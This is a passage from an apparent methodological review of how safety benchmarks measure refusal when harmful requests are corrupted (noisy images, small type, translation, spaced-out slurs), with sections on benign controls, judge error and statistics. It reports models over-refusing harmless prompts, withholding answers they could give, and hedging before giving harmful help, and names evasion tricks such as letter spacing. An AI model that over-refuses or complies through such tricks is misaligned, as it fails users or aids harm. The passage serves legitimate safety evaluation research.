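Most alterations raised refusal of harmful pictures by 0.05 to 0.12 and lowered direct answers by 5 to 15%. The models that refused most on clean pictures also changed most. GPT-4.1's rates moved by more than 0.25 across the alterations, while the Gemini and GPT-5 families' rates moved by less than 0.05 on average. Translation into Chinese had some of the largest effects, cutting GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 0.86 to 0.62.

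A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 0.70 to 0.82. With 1,200 harmful pictures, chance can't plausibly explain a change that large. DUAL-Bench suggests that GPT-4.1 reacts to the noise itself, perhaps because safety training on attackers' noisy images taught it to treat noise as a warning sign. This is possible, since adversarial images often look noisy. But DUAL-Bench calls the rise abnormal even though 0.12 is within the range it gives for most alterations, so the rise may be GPT-4.1's usual reaction to a harder picture.

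DUAL-Bench's charts of refusal under alteration cover only the harmful pictures. If noise alone makes GPT-4.1 more likely to refuse, it should also refuse the benign twins more often when their backgrounds are noisy. If it doesn't, the noise may increase refusals only for text that already looks suspicious.

Even that comparison might miss the effect, because the DUAL-Bench researchers removed anything sensitive from the twins and used a model prone to over-refusal to help find what they had missed. Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank picture made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini much more likely to refuse harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, but each model refused 2% of neutral instructions with or without the picture. A request for a lasagna recipe might similarly get an answer on any background. A better test would add harmless sentences that sound sensitive, such as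 a question about how to recognise signs of self-harm in a friend.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of noise without obscuring any words. They typed a harmless question and attached a blank image, pure Gaussian noise or an ordinary photograph. The refusal rates, averaged over their ten models, were as follows.

| Attached picture | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Blank | 4.6% |
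| Gaussian noise | 7.2% |
| Ordinary photograph | 13.9% |

In all ten models, noise drew more refusals than a blank picture, and ordinary photographs drew more than noise. Noise therefore seems to have a small effect of its own. But if these models had mainly learned to associate noise with attacks, noise should have drawn more refusals than photographs did. The models may refuse more often when a picture contains more material, or an unrelated photograph may confuse them and lead them to answer that it doesn't help with the question. GPT-4.1 wasn't among the ten, so it could still be particularly sensitive to noise.

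Other irrelevant features of a picture can affect refusal just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused harmless prompts 22 points more often with a black canvas attached than with a white one of the same size. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, replacing a blank strip with a caption about a mountain landscape raised refusal by 28 points. Heavy JPEG compression of that caption, a true corruption, made little difference. Compared with plain text, Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose 57 points with the uncompressed caption and 56 with the compressed one. For GPT-4o mini, the increases were 30 and 25 points.

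Their method would suit a test of noise. They sent each prompt with both pictures in the same run and counted how many replies changed in each direction. For some features, they also made three separate pictures of each kind to check that the result didn't depend on one file. Researchers studying GPT-4.1 could do the same with several noise patterns and, for comparison, photographic backgrounds that make the words equally hard to read. They could then type the sentence and attach the noise as a separate picture. If refusal rose in both arrangements, noise itself would be the likely cause. If it rose only when the noise was behind the words, the difficulty of reading them would be a better explanation.

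### Who can read the pictures?

DUAL-Bench used Google's text-recognition software to confirm that the words in the pictures stayed legible, and calls the result its gold standard. This check rules out pictures in which the text has disappeared, but it can't establish that each of the 18 models read the text, because text-recognition software and a vision-language model can differ widely on the same picture, as they did on simulated scans.

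Whether people can read a picture is no better a guide to whether a model can. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports sharp drops in models' accuracy on altered Chinese and English text that people still read easily. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) laid sharply outlined text over softly shaded text in 300 pictures. People could read both layers, but most of the six recent commercial models tested read only the outlined layer at high resolution and almost never recovered all of the shaded one. These designs are much stranger than a tilted screenshot, but they show that models can miss words that people can read.

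Models can also understand text less well when it is shown as an undamaged picture. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same 1,500 questions as typed text and as pictures. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69.5% on typed text to 57.8% on pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. A readability check therefore has to use the model being tested and measure comprehension as well as word recognition, because a model may recognise every word in a picture and still reason less well about what the words mean.

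### What the "unsafe" score counts

In an appendix, *DUAL-Bench* tests ten alterations on five models, scoring safe and unsafe pictures separately. It reports that large models stay close to 1.0 on safe pictures but fluctuate on unsafe ones. Its most striking example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.34 on unsafe pictures with small type. A reader could easily take this to mean that small type made the model behave unsafely two times out of three.

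The appendix doesn't define the score, but its results suggest a different meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.15 on safe pictures with mirrored text and 0.11 on the unsafe ones. It had no reason to refuse harmless sentences, so it must have failed to read them. If the unsafe score measured safe behaviour, that failure should have raised it, because a model can't help with an instruction it can't read. The researchers also call the scores accuracy and use the safe ones as evidence of reading ability. The score is most likely the share of pictures whose content the model correctly reported. If so, a low unsafe score means that the model misread the pictures or withheld their content, and 0.34 doesn't show that Gemini gave more harmful help.

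The benign twins help separate misreading from withholding. The last column below shows how far Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on unsafe pictures falls below its score on safe ones, as a share of the safe score. If the model misread both kinds equally often, this share estimates how often it withheld content it could read.

| Alteration | Safe | Unsafe | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.70 | 24% |
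| Photograph behind text | 0.97 | 0.84 | 13% |
| Noise behind text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 26% |
| Rotation | 0.99 | 0.86 | 13% |
| Small type | 0.72 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Chinese | 0.97 | 0.62 | 36% |
| Arabic | 0.94 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Urdu | 0.99 | 0.92 | 7% |

Small type also lowered the safe score, from 0.92 to 0.72, so reading problems probably account for part of the fall to 0.34. They don't account for all of it, since the relative shortfall more than doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a poor example of a model that stays near 1.0 on safe pictures. GPT-5-Mini is a better example, scoring at least 0.96 on every version except mirrored text, but its unsafe scores hardly varied either.

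Noise barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's shortfall, and the other four models' unsafe scores fell by at most 0.03. GPT-4.1 wasn't in this trial, but the result doesn't suggest that sensitivity to noise is common.

Rotating the picture or using a photographic background roughly halved the shortfall and slightly raised the safe score. If the score measures correct reporting, Gemini could read these pictures and became less reluctant to repeat their text. That resembles selective failure, where the model still understands the request but is less likely to refuse, although repeating a harmful question is much less serious than answering it. Urdu reduced the shortfall even further, while Chinese and Arabic increased it, so we can't treat "another language" as a single kind of damage.

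DUAL-Bench also used this trial to choose the five alterations for its main benchmark, keeping those that hardly affected reading of the safe pictures but still changed results on the unsafe ones. The first criterion is sensible, but the second makes the benchmark more likely to find an effect on refusal, so the usual rise of 0.05 to 0.12 may not apply to ordinary damage in general.

### What benign twins can establish

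Benign twins are a good control for whole groups of pictures when the score depends on correct reading. On mirrored text, for example, Flash-Lite's low safe score shows that its low unsafe score wasn't due to caution. The main benchmark's scoring weakens this control because its judges count any attempt to answer as a direct answer, however inaccurate. A model that saw only "black text on a white background" would pass, so GPT-5's 0% refusal rate on benign pictures doesn't prove that it read all of them.

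Failures on benign twins can also have several causes. Llama 4 Scout gave direct answers to only 87.3% of them. The main text attributes this mostly to the model carrying out the instruction in the picture instead of describing it, while the appendix attributes it to an inability to extract the text. Both explanations can't apply to the same failure, because the model has to read an instruction to carry it out. On benign pictures, the label "refusal" covers both kinds of failure, as well as replies that the text is unreadable, which are abstentions. GPT-4.1's few benign refusals include at least one case in which it followed the written instruction.

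It would help to ask the model a second question about the same picture. For a benign twin, researchers could ask the model to answer the question in the picture and check whether the answer fits. For a harmful picture, they could ask for a paraphrase, then use the results on the twin to estimate how often the model fails to paraphrase because it misread the picture. As with any matched benign request, this estimate would be less reliable when the harmful word is rarer than its replacement, as when "lasagna" replaces "napalm".

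### One strength of each alteration

DUAL-Bench tests each alteration at only one strength, so its results don't form a curve. The researchers chose smaller type that was still legible, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's safe score shows that it was already struggling. Slightly larger type might have fixed only its reading, or it might have removed its reluctance too, and testing one size can't distinguish these possibilities. Using a single strength also prevents fair comparisons between alterations, since noise may have affected GPT-4.1 more than rotation did only because the noise was stronger.

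A graded version could vary type size, as Liu and colleagues did in preliminary tests of two models at five sizes from 9 to 64 points. Accuracy was lowest at 9 points and highest at 32 to 48. At 64 points it levelled off or dipped, because larger type spreads a question over more lines. The severity scale for type size therefore has to start from the size a model reads best, which may not be the largest.

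In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested twelve type sizes and found that harmful compliance rose steeply from the smallest size and then levelled off. A benchmark with one small size could fall on the steep part for one model and on the plateau for another. The models would then seem to differ in caution, even if the difference came mainly from how well they read small text. If every harmful picture and its twin came in several sizes, researchers could see whether a model's reading or its refusal changed first.

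## Confusion and unreadable inputs counted as safety

A separate label for deflection, like the one in *SpeechJBB*, keeps a model's confusion from counting as safety, but many safety tests don't have one. A study of offensive language in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, measured both comprehension and unwanted output, and its results show how misleading a score based on output alone can be.

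### Slurs with spaces in them

For *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, researchers in Dhaka asked five models to explain 53 Bangla slurs and their closest English equivalents, which produced 265 replies per language in each condition. In each prompt, a 21-year-old student says someone called him a word and asks what it means. Annotators recorded whether each reply explained the slur correctly. They also recorded whether it repeated the slur, which the researchers count as a failure of "containment".

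| Form of the prompt | Bangla slur understood | Bangla slur repeated | English slur understood | English slur repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual spelling | 89.06% | 92.83% | 96.98% | 92.83% |
| Bangla in Latin script | 83.77% | 95.47% | – | – |
| Spaces between the slur's letters | 76.23% | 68.68% | 87.55% | 45.28% |
| Request for a step-by-step explanation | 94.72% | 96.23% | 98.49% | 94.72% |

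Adding spaces lowered repetition of the Bangla slurs by 24 points, which a safety score based on repetition would show as a large improvement. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that the models were confused rather than cautious. The spaces had split the words into unfamiliar fragments, and the models produced nonsense or objected to the format before they could repeat anything. The researchers call this a "containment mirage". In their clearest example, all five models correctly explained a common slur written without the spaces, but when the spaces were added, only one explained it and none repeated it.

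Confusion doesn't account for the whole fall, though. In English, the models explained 232 of the spaced slurs correctly but repeated only 120, so at least 112 replies explained the slur without repeating it. The Bangla results also differ between models. This table gives the number of slurs out of 53.

| Model | Understood, usual spelling | Understood, spaced | Repeated, usual spelling | Repeated, spaced |
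|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 34 | 50 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 38 | 51 | 33 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 48 | 41 | 50 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 | 47 | 47 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42 | 42 | 48 | 37 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini fit the researchers' explanation, since both understood far fewer slurs when the letters were spaced out. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, understood as many as before but repeated 11 fewer. The spacing may have triggered more caution, because it is a familiar way to get a rude word past a filter. The model may also have copied the slur with its spaces, which the annotators might not have counted as repeating it. The researchers recorded refusals but give no refusal rate for this condition, so their figures can't show which happened.

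The spacing is also unusual damage, because the researchers put spaces only inside the slur, while a bad scan would space out other words too.

Writing the Bangla prompts in Latin script lowered average comprehension but raised repetition by seven replies out of 265, a difference that could easily be chance. The English prompts were already in Latin script, so this condition was in effect a second run for them, and DeepSeek repeated 50 of the 53 English slurs, up from 47 in the first run. Comprehension didn't fall for gpt-oss-120b, which understood 51 slurs in Latin script and only 42 in Bangla script.

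Repeating a slur while explaining it is different from complying with a harmful request. The student wants to know what an insult means, and a helpful answer may quote it, as a dictionary would, so refusing him would be over-refusal. The researchers present the step-by-step condition as their strongest evidence that models can understand more while becoming less safe, because comprehension and repetition rose together. But a model that explains a word part by part will naturally write the word. The study is better evidence about scoring than about safety, because it shows that a measure of unwanted output can improve by 24 points while the models understand less.

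### Harmful requests in a weaker language

The same thing happens with requests that a model should refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the URL of a web page that supports the harmful act. The model chose whether to fetch the page and then had to answer.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, fetched the page for 64.2% of the English requests, and 40.0% of the answers that followed were harmful. In Swahili, it fetched the page for 98.0% of requests, but only 10.8% of the answers that followed were harmful. Greater caution is unlikely to explain the lower harm rate, since the model fetched the page for almost every Swahili request. Its Swahili was probably too weak for it to recognise the requests or give useful answers.

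An automated audit of four small models supports this reading. When the models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of their non-harmful replies were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either cited language difficulties or were unusable. By contrast, the average harm rate of the four proprietary models in the study rose from 46.5% for requests in English to 60.7% for requests in four languages with less text online. A ranking by harm rate could therefore favour the models that understand least.

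*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests that draw on several images. It compared two models with versions trained to reason, and the models that understood the prompts better also complied with harmful requests more often. Two pairs of models are little evidence on their own, but the result agrees with the language study.

One correction, which Aloufi and colleagues also used, is to score only the requests that the model understood. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that take in sound, pictures and text. It asks the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives, and five judge models compare the model's description with the original content. Suppose a model understands 95 of 100 clean requests and gives harmful help with 19 of those 95. After the requests are damaged, it understands 40 and gives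 harmful help with 12 of those 40. The rate of harmful help falls from 19% to 12% across all requests but rises from 20% to 30% among those the model understood.

The 40 requests that remain readable may be unusually easy, as can happen with any score limited to understood requests. Pan and colleagues also don't show how this rate changes with severity. They use only one level of noise in their speech recordings, which they adjusted until transcription software recovered every word.

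### Pictures that models can't make out

A model can respond to an unreadable input by stating that the input is unreadable. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, measured how often this happens with photographs damaged by three of ImageNet-C's methods (Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression) at five severity levels each. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V, all several generations old, answered 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks about the clean and damaged images.

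All the questions were harmless, so most of the refusals were abstentions. The models refused mainly at the higher severity levels. On the easy questions, all three refused at similar rates under Gaussian noise and rarely refused compressed images, but GPT-4V refused much more often than the others under blur. On the hard questions, Claude and Gemini refused about as often as on the easy ones, while GPT-4V refused far more. Out of 208 counting attempts each, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never, even though the models' stated ranges included the correct number less than a quarter of the time in most conditions.

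Abstention can also come too late. In one example, GPT-4V was asked what was on a sheep, and the correct answer was an ear tag. It answered correctly on the clean image and at severity level 1. It reported nothing unusual at levels 2 and 3, then a blue blanket with 90% confidence at level 4. It didn't say the image was too distorted to tell until level 5. A model could respond to a corrupted harmful request in the same way, first misreading it and deflecting, then abstaining once the corruption is worse.

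In eight cases, Gemini's safety settings blocked a damaged photograph, although none of the images in the study was explicit. The researchers think Gemini probably mistook the distortion for explicit content. The stated reason for these refusals was safety, but they happened because Gemini couldn't make out the picture. A test containing only harmful images would have counted them as successes.

Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of their accuracy figures, since a refusal is neither right nor wrong. This is reasonable, but it means that refusing the hardest images can raise a model's accuracy. Readers need the refusal rate beside the accuracy to see how much of the test the model attempted.

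### How instructions change abstention

How often a model abstains also depends on whether its instructions allow it. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked six models to sort 1,000 damaged photographs into ten categories. When the instructions allowed the answer "unknown", the models rejected more images as Gaussian noise increased, and they were more accurate on the images they did classify. Without that permission, some of the larger models still rejected very noisy images, but accuracy fell as the noise grew.

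Allowing a model to abstain can make it reject readable images too. In another test, Wang and Nalisnick asked models to label pictures of heart recordings as normal or abnormal and to reject anything else. GPT-4o mini rejected all 500 fakes, but its published precision of 0.36 implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings. A benchmark therefore needs readable inputs as a control for abstention, just as it needs harmless requests as a control for refusal.

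Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, kept the images clear and changed only the instructions. They gave three open models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three collections, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. The table shows how the abstention rate changed.

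| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% to 32% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 56% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0% to 13% | 0% to 3% | 0% to 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% to 44% | 4% to 40% | 6% to 36% |

The instruction that Gupta and Chakraborty call a safety constraint is about uncertainty and unsupported claims, not harm. They detected abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible", which probably inflates the figures for POPE, whose questions are about whether an object is in the picture. Asked whether a picture contained a car, Qwen3-VL answered "No" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. The second reply counted as an abstention, although it arguably gives the same answer.

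They then tested whether the abstaining models had stopped using the images. They blurred each picture heavily and measured the change in the model's score for the first token of its original reply. The score still depended on the picture when the model abstained, so they concluded that the model could see the answer but withheld it. But a model also has to use a picture to judge that the picture is unclear, so this test can't show that the model had found the answer.

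A second experiment gives better evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty pushed the models' hidden states away from a direction associated with abstaining. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose by 18 percentage points and wrong ones by 5. Evidently, it could have correctly answered many of the questions on which it had abstained. On POPE, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions.

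Both studies give a reason to keep a refusal benchmark's standing instructions the same at every severity level. They also show that a reply such as "I can't make this out" is weak evidence that the input was unreadable.

### RefusalBench and flawed information

A model can have good reason to decline even when the text is legible. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions that a model must answer from supplied documents. It is unrelated to Weidener and colleagues' set of biology prompts of the same name.

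Muhamed and colleagues start with questions that leading models can answer, then introduce a flaw into the question or the documents. They use six types of flaw, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises, each at three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity, where the flaw is minor, but decline at medium and high intensity. On the benchmark's 1,600 single-document items, refusal rose with intensity in every model, with the largest increase, an average of 47 points, between low and medium.

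That rise is desirable only if it starts at the intensity where the model should begin refusing. GPT-4o declined 62.8% of the low-intensity questions, which it should have answered, and missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 17.8% and missed 21.5%. It did much better on Youden's *J*, scoring about 0.61 compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o.

The models also had to choose a reason for declining from a list. GPT-4o chose the right reason in only 54.1% of its refusals. It scored 98.2% on missing information and below 52% on every other type. Since models in general used "missing information" as a catch-all, the high score may partly reflect a default answer. The reason a model chooses is therefore not reliable evidence of which problem it detected.

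This design would be harder to apply to damaged requests, because one model may be able to read a misspelled request that another cannot. Each model therefore needs its own boundary between answering and declining. When a fact is missing from a document, a single boundary can work for all models because none of them can find the fact there.

### Four labels for a reply

The four outcomes of a damaged harmful request can serve as labels for replies. In the invented examples below, a user asks in badly typed text how to secretly read a housemate's private messages.

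| Reply | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't help you read someone's messages without their consent." | Refusal for harm | It declines and identifies the harm |
| "Your message is too garbled for me to read." | Abstention | It declines because of the damage |
| "Here are some tips for getting on with a housemate." | Deflection | It answers a different question |
| "You really shouldn't do this, but here is how," followed by working steps | Compliance | It gives usable help despite the warning |

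Judges should look for compliance first, because a reply can open like a refusal and still do harm. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models sometimes hedged and then helped with the study's highest-risk prompts. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, similarly classifies a refusal followed by harmful help as unsafe.

The scoring rubric in *AfriGuard* also separates safety handling from "incidental non-assistance", in which a reply does no harm only because it is incoherent, irrelevant or mistaken. Such replies get a low safety score, which stops confusion from counting as safety. On a severity scale, though, the same rule would make every model seem more dangerous as the input became unreadable, even if none gave any harmful help. Deflection needs its own label because it doesn't show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

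A bare "I can't help with that" is hard to classify because it could mean either "cannot" or "should not", an earlier distinction that Weidener and colleagues draw on. If the model can correctly paraphrase the same damaged request, the reply is more likely a refusal for harm. Otherwise, it should stay in a separate count of unexplained refusals.

Empty replies, which *SpeechJBB* counted as refusals, also need a separate count. When the Dhaka researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to rate the offensiveness of 100 slurs in a fixed format, it returned nothing for 78 of them. They too counted these empty replies as refusals, although the model may only have failed to produce the format.

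Matched benign requests can show whether a model uses "I can't read this" as a polite refusal. Suppose it gives that reply to 30% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones with the same corruption. If the two sets are equally hard to read, the corruption explains only about 10 of the 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining replies are probably refusals because the requests are harmful.

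## Judges, repeated trials and the worst case

An ImageNet-C score depends only on whether a classifier's answers match the correct labels. A refusal benchmark usually needs a judge model to label each reply, and the judge's mistakes become part of the results.

### How often judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common automated judges on two sets of English replies that people had labelled. One set had 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 95.2% of these replies. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, matched them on 85.5%.

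The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 77.9%: people had labelled only 73 of the 330 replies as harmful successes. The published scores imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy only slightly above chance on a balanced sample. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore describes difficult cases, and the sample leaves out any harmful replies that the first judge missed. The result still matters for damaged requests, since half-understood requests probably produce more of these difficult replies.

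Adding more judges may not help much. In the same study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote would have kept the error.

Other evidence is more favourable to judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judge models and three people rated the severity of 80 examples on a five-point scale. Judges and people gave final replies exactly the same score 86.7% of the time, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. The sample is small, but it shows that judges can be reliable.

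A judge's error rates also depend on which replies researchers use to measure them. The industry consortium MLCommons tested its judge on 859 human-labelled replies, most of them labelled by one person. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it flagged safe replies that often throughout the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would get an unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the benchmark's average unsafe rates are 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for requests altered by attacks. The judge almost certainly flags a smaller share of safe replies in the full benchmark than in the test set, so researchers can't use the published error rates to correct the results.

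### What shifts a verdict

A judge's verdict can change when only the style of a reply changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies as stories, news items or bullet points. Human labels stayed almost the same, but one judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful replies when they were written as stories, up from 6 in their original form. Another judge, Llama Guard 3, hardly changed. An apologetic opening can have an even larger effect, shifting judges' preferences by up to 98% in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This is a particular problem for a refusal benchmark because some replies apologise and then help.

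Garbled text also makes grading less accurate. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model graded students' answers less accurately when they contained typing and scanning errors. A chatbot usually replies in clean text even when the request is garbled, but the judge normally reads both. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by showing the judge the original request instead of the garbled one, as Maple and colleagues do with disguised requests.

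Judges are also less reliable in some languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on the same questions and answers in different languages, and were least consistent in low-resource languages, which have little text online. Larger judges and judges with multilingual training were no more consistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. Reliability also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges recognised explicit violence better than unsafe financial advice.

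Clearer instructions may not fix these problems. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. Designers of a benchmark that defines deflection or abstention in its own way can't assume that the judge applies that definition.

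### How a judge can create a false curve

A judge with constant error rates distorts every severity level in the same way. The greater danger is a judge that makes more mistakes as the damage gets worse. Let *H* be the true rate of harmful compliance, *a* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate that the benchmark will report, on average, as

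reported rate = *aH* + *f*(1 − *H*)

If *a* and *f* are known, researchers can recover the true rate:

*H* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

In this invented example, the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies at every corruption level. Only the judge's false alarms increase with corruption, perhaps because it misclassifies confused replies as compliance. Most disagreements between the judge and people in *SpeechJBB* also involved deflection.

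| Severity level | True harmful compliance | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Reported compliance | Corrected with level 0 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5% | 2% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 21.6% | 22.3% |

Reported compliance more than triples, although the model's behaviour never changes. The last column shows the rates researchers would get if they corrected every level using the judge's errors on clean requests. The correction works at level 0 but makes the false rise slightly steeper overall. The opposite error can hide a real failure. If true compliance doubled from 10% to 20% while the share of harmful replies caught by the judge fell from 90% to 45%, the judge would catch the same number at both levels.

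Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of problem in real data. A judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden's *J*, here the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong ones it accepted, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. A judge's *J* could also differ between severity levels, so people need to label a sample of replies at each level.

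Those samples can't be tiny. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a classifier finds 88% of 30 positive examples. The 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 72% to 96%, too wide to show whether a judge has become moderately worse. And if only 2% of replies are harmful, people would have to read about 1,500 random replies to find 30 harmful ones. They can read fewer if they label a larger share of the flagged replies than of the unflagged ones and weight the results to match the full set, provided that they still read enough unflagged replies to find what the judge missed.

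### Replies that change between runs

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is run on the same file. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token, labels changed across five runs for 5% to 12% of requests. Some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model.

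Corruption adds another source of randomness. A program that misspells one word in ten can damage the same request in many ways, some of which will affect the reply more than others. Testing several versions of each request makes sense, but 25 versions of one request provide much less information than 25 different requests. Replies to versions of one request tend to be similar because they concern the same subject and harm.

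The size of the loss depends on how strongly replies to the same request are correlated. With *n* requests, *m* versions of each and a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent replies is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 requests, 25 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,500/13, or about 192. Adding more versions could never raise it above 200. Researchers who want a more precise average should spend most of their budget on new requests.

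Treating all 2,500 replies as independent would make the error bars far too narrow. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test tripled after accounting for groups of questions about the same passage. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) repeated trials under the same conditions, and a similar adjustment widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1. For damaged requests, the simplest remedy is to average the replies to each request, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between these averages.

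### Comparing the same requests

Testing the same requests at every level removes differences in difficulty and makes changes easier to detect. Suppose a model refuses 184 of 200 clean requests and 166 of the same 200 at level 3, a fall of 9 points, from 92% to 83%. If the two rates came from separate sets of 200 requests, the 95% interval for the fall would be about 2.6 to 15.4 points.

Suppose the researchers match the replies and find that 20 requests changed from refused to not refused, while 2 changed the other way. McNemar's test, one of the methods in the statistics package *evalci* (2026), uses only these 22 changes. If damage had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 experiments. Ordinary variation between runs doesn't bias the test, because it produces changes in both directions equally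 often.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Bonett and Price's interval for the size of the fall, which adds one to each count of changes and two to the number of requests before applying the usual formula. Here it gives 4.3 to 13.5 points, noticeably narrower than the unmatched interval. If the benchmark uses several damaged versions of each request, the analysis must also allow for clustering.

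### When failures are rare

A well-trained model may give harmful help so seldom that standard error bars stop making sense. The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* from *n* requests is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2 harmful replies to 100 requests, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative rate is impossible. With no harmful replies, the interval has no width at all, as if 100 tests could prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations with 100 questions in which supposed 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

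[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 harmful replies out of 100, this becomes

(0.0392 ± 0.0335) / 1.0384

so the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%. For no harmful replies out of 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%.

Suppose researchers find 2 harmful replies on clean text and then test a damaged version of each request. In the best case for detection, the same 2 requests still get harmful replies and every change is from safe to harmful. McNemar's test then needs at least 6 new harmful replies to reach the usual 5% significance level, so the total has to rise from 2 to 8. With two separate sets of 100 requests, it would have to rise from 2 to 10.

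Those are the smallest observed rises that would count as significant. A true rise of 6 points would often produce fewer than 6 new failures by chance. The true rate has to rise by about 8 points, from 2% to 10%, for an 80% chance of detection. A benchmark of 100 requests would therefore usually miss a doubling from 2% to 4%. An 80% chance of detecting that doubling would take about 400 requests in the best matched case and more than 1,100 per level with separate sets.

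This matters for selective failure ranges, since small changes are hardest to detect in the safest models. A result of "no significant rise" on 100 requests may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

### An average and at least one failure

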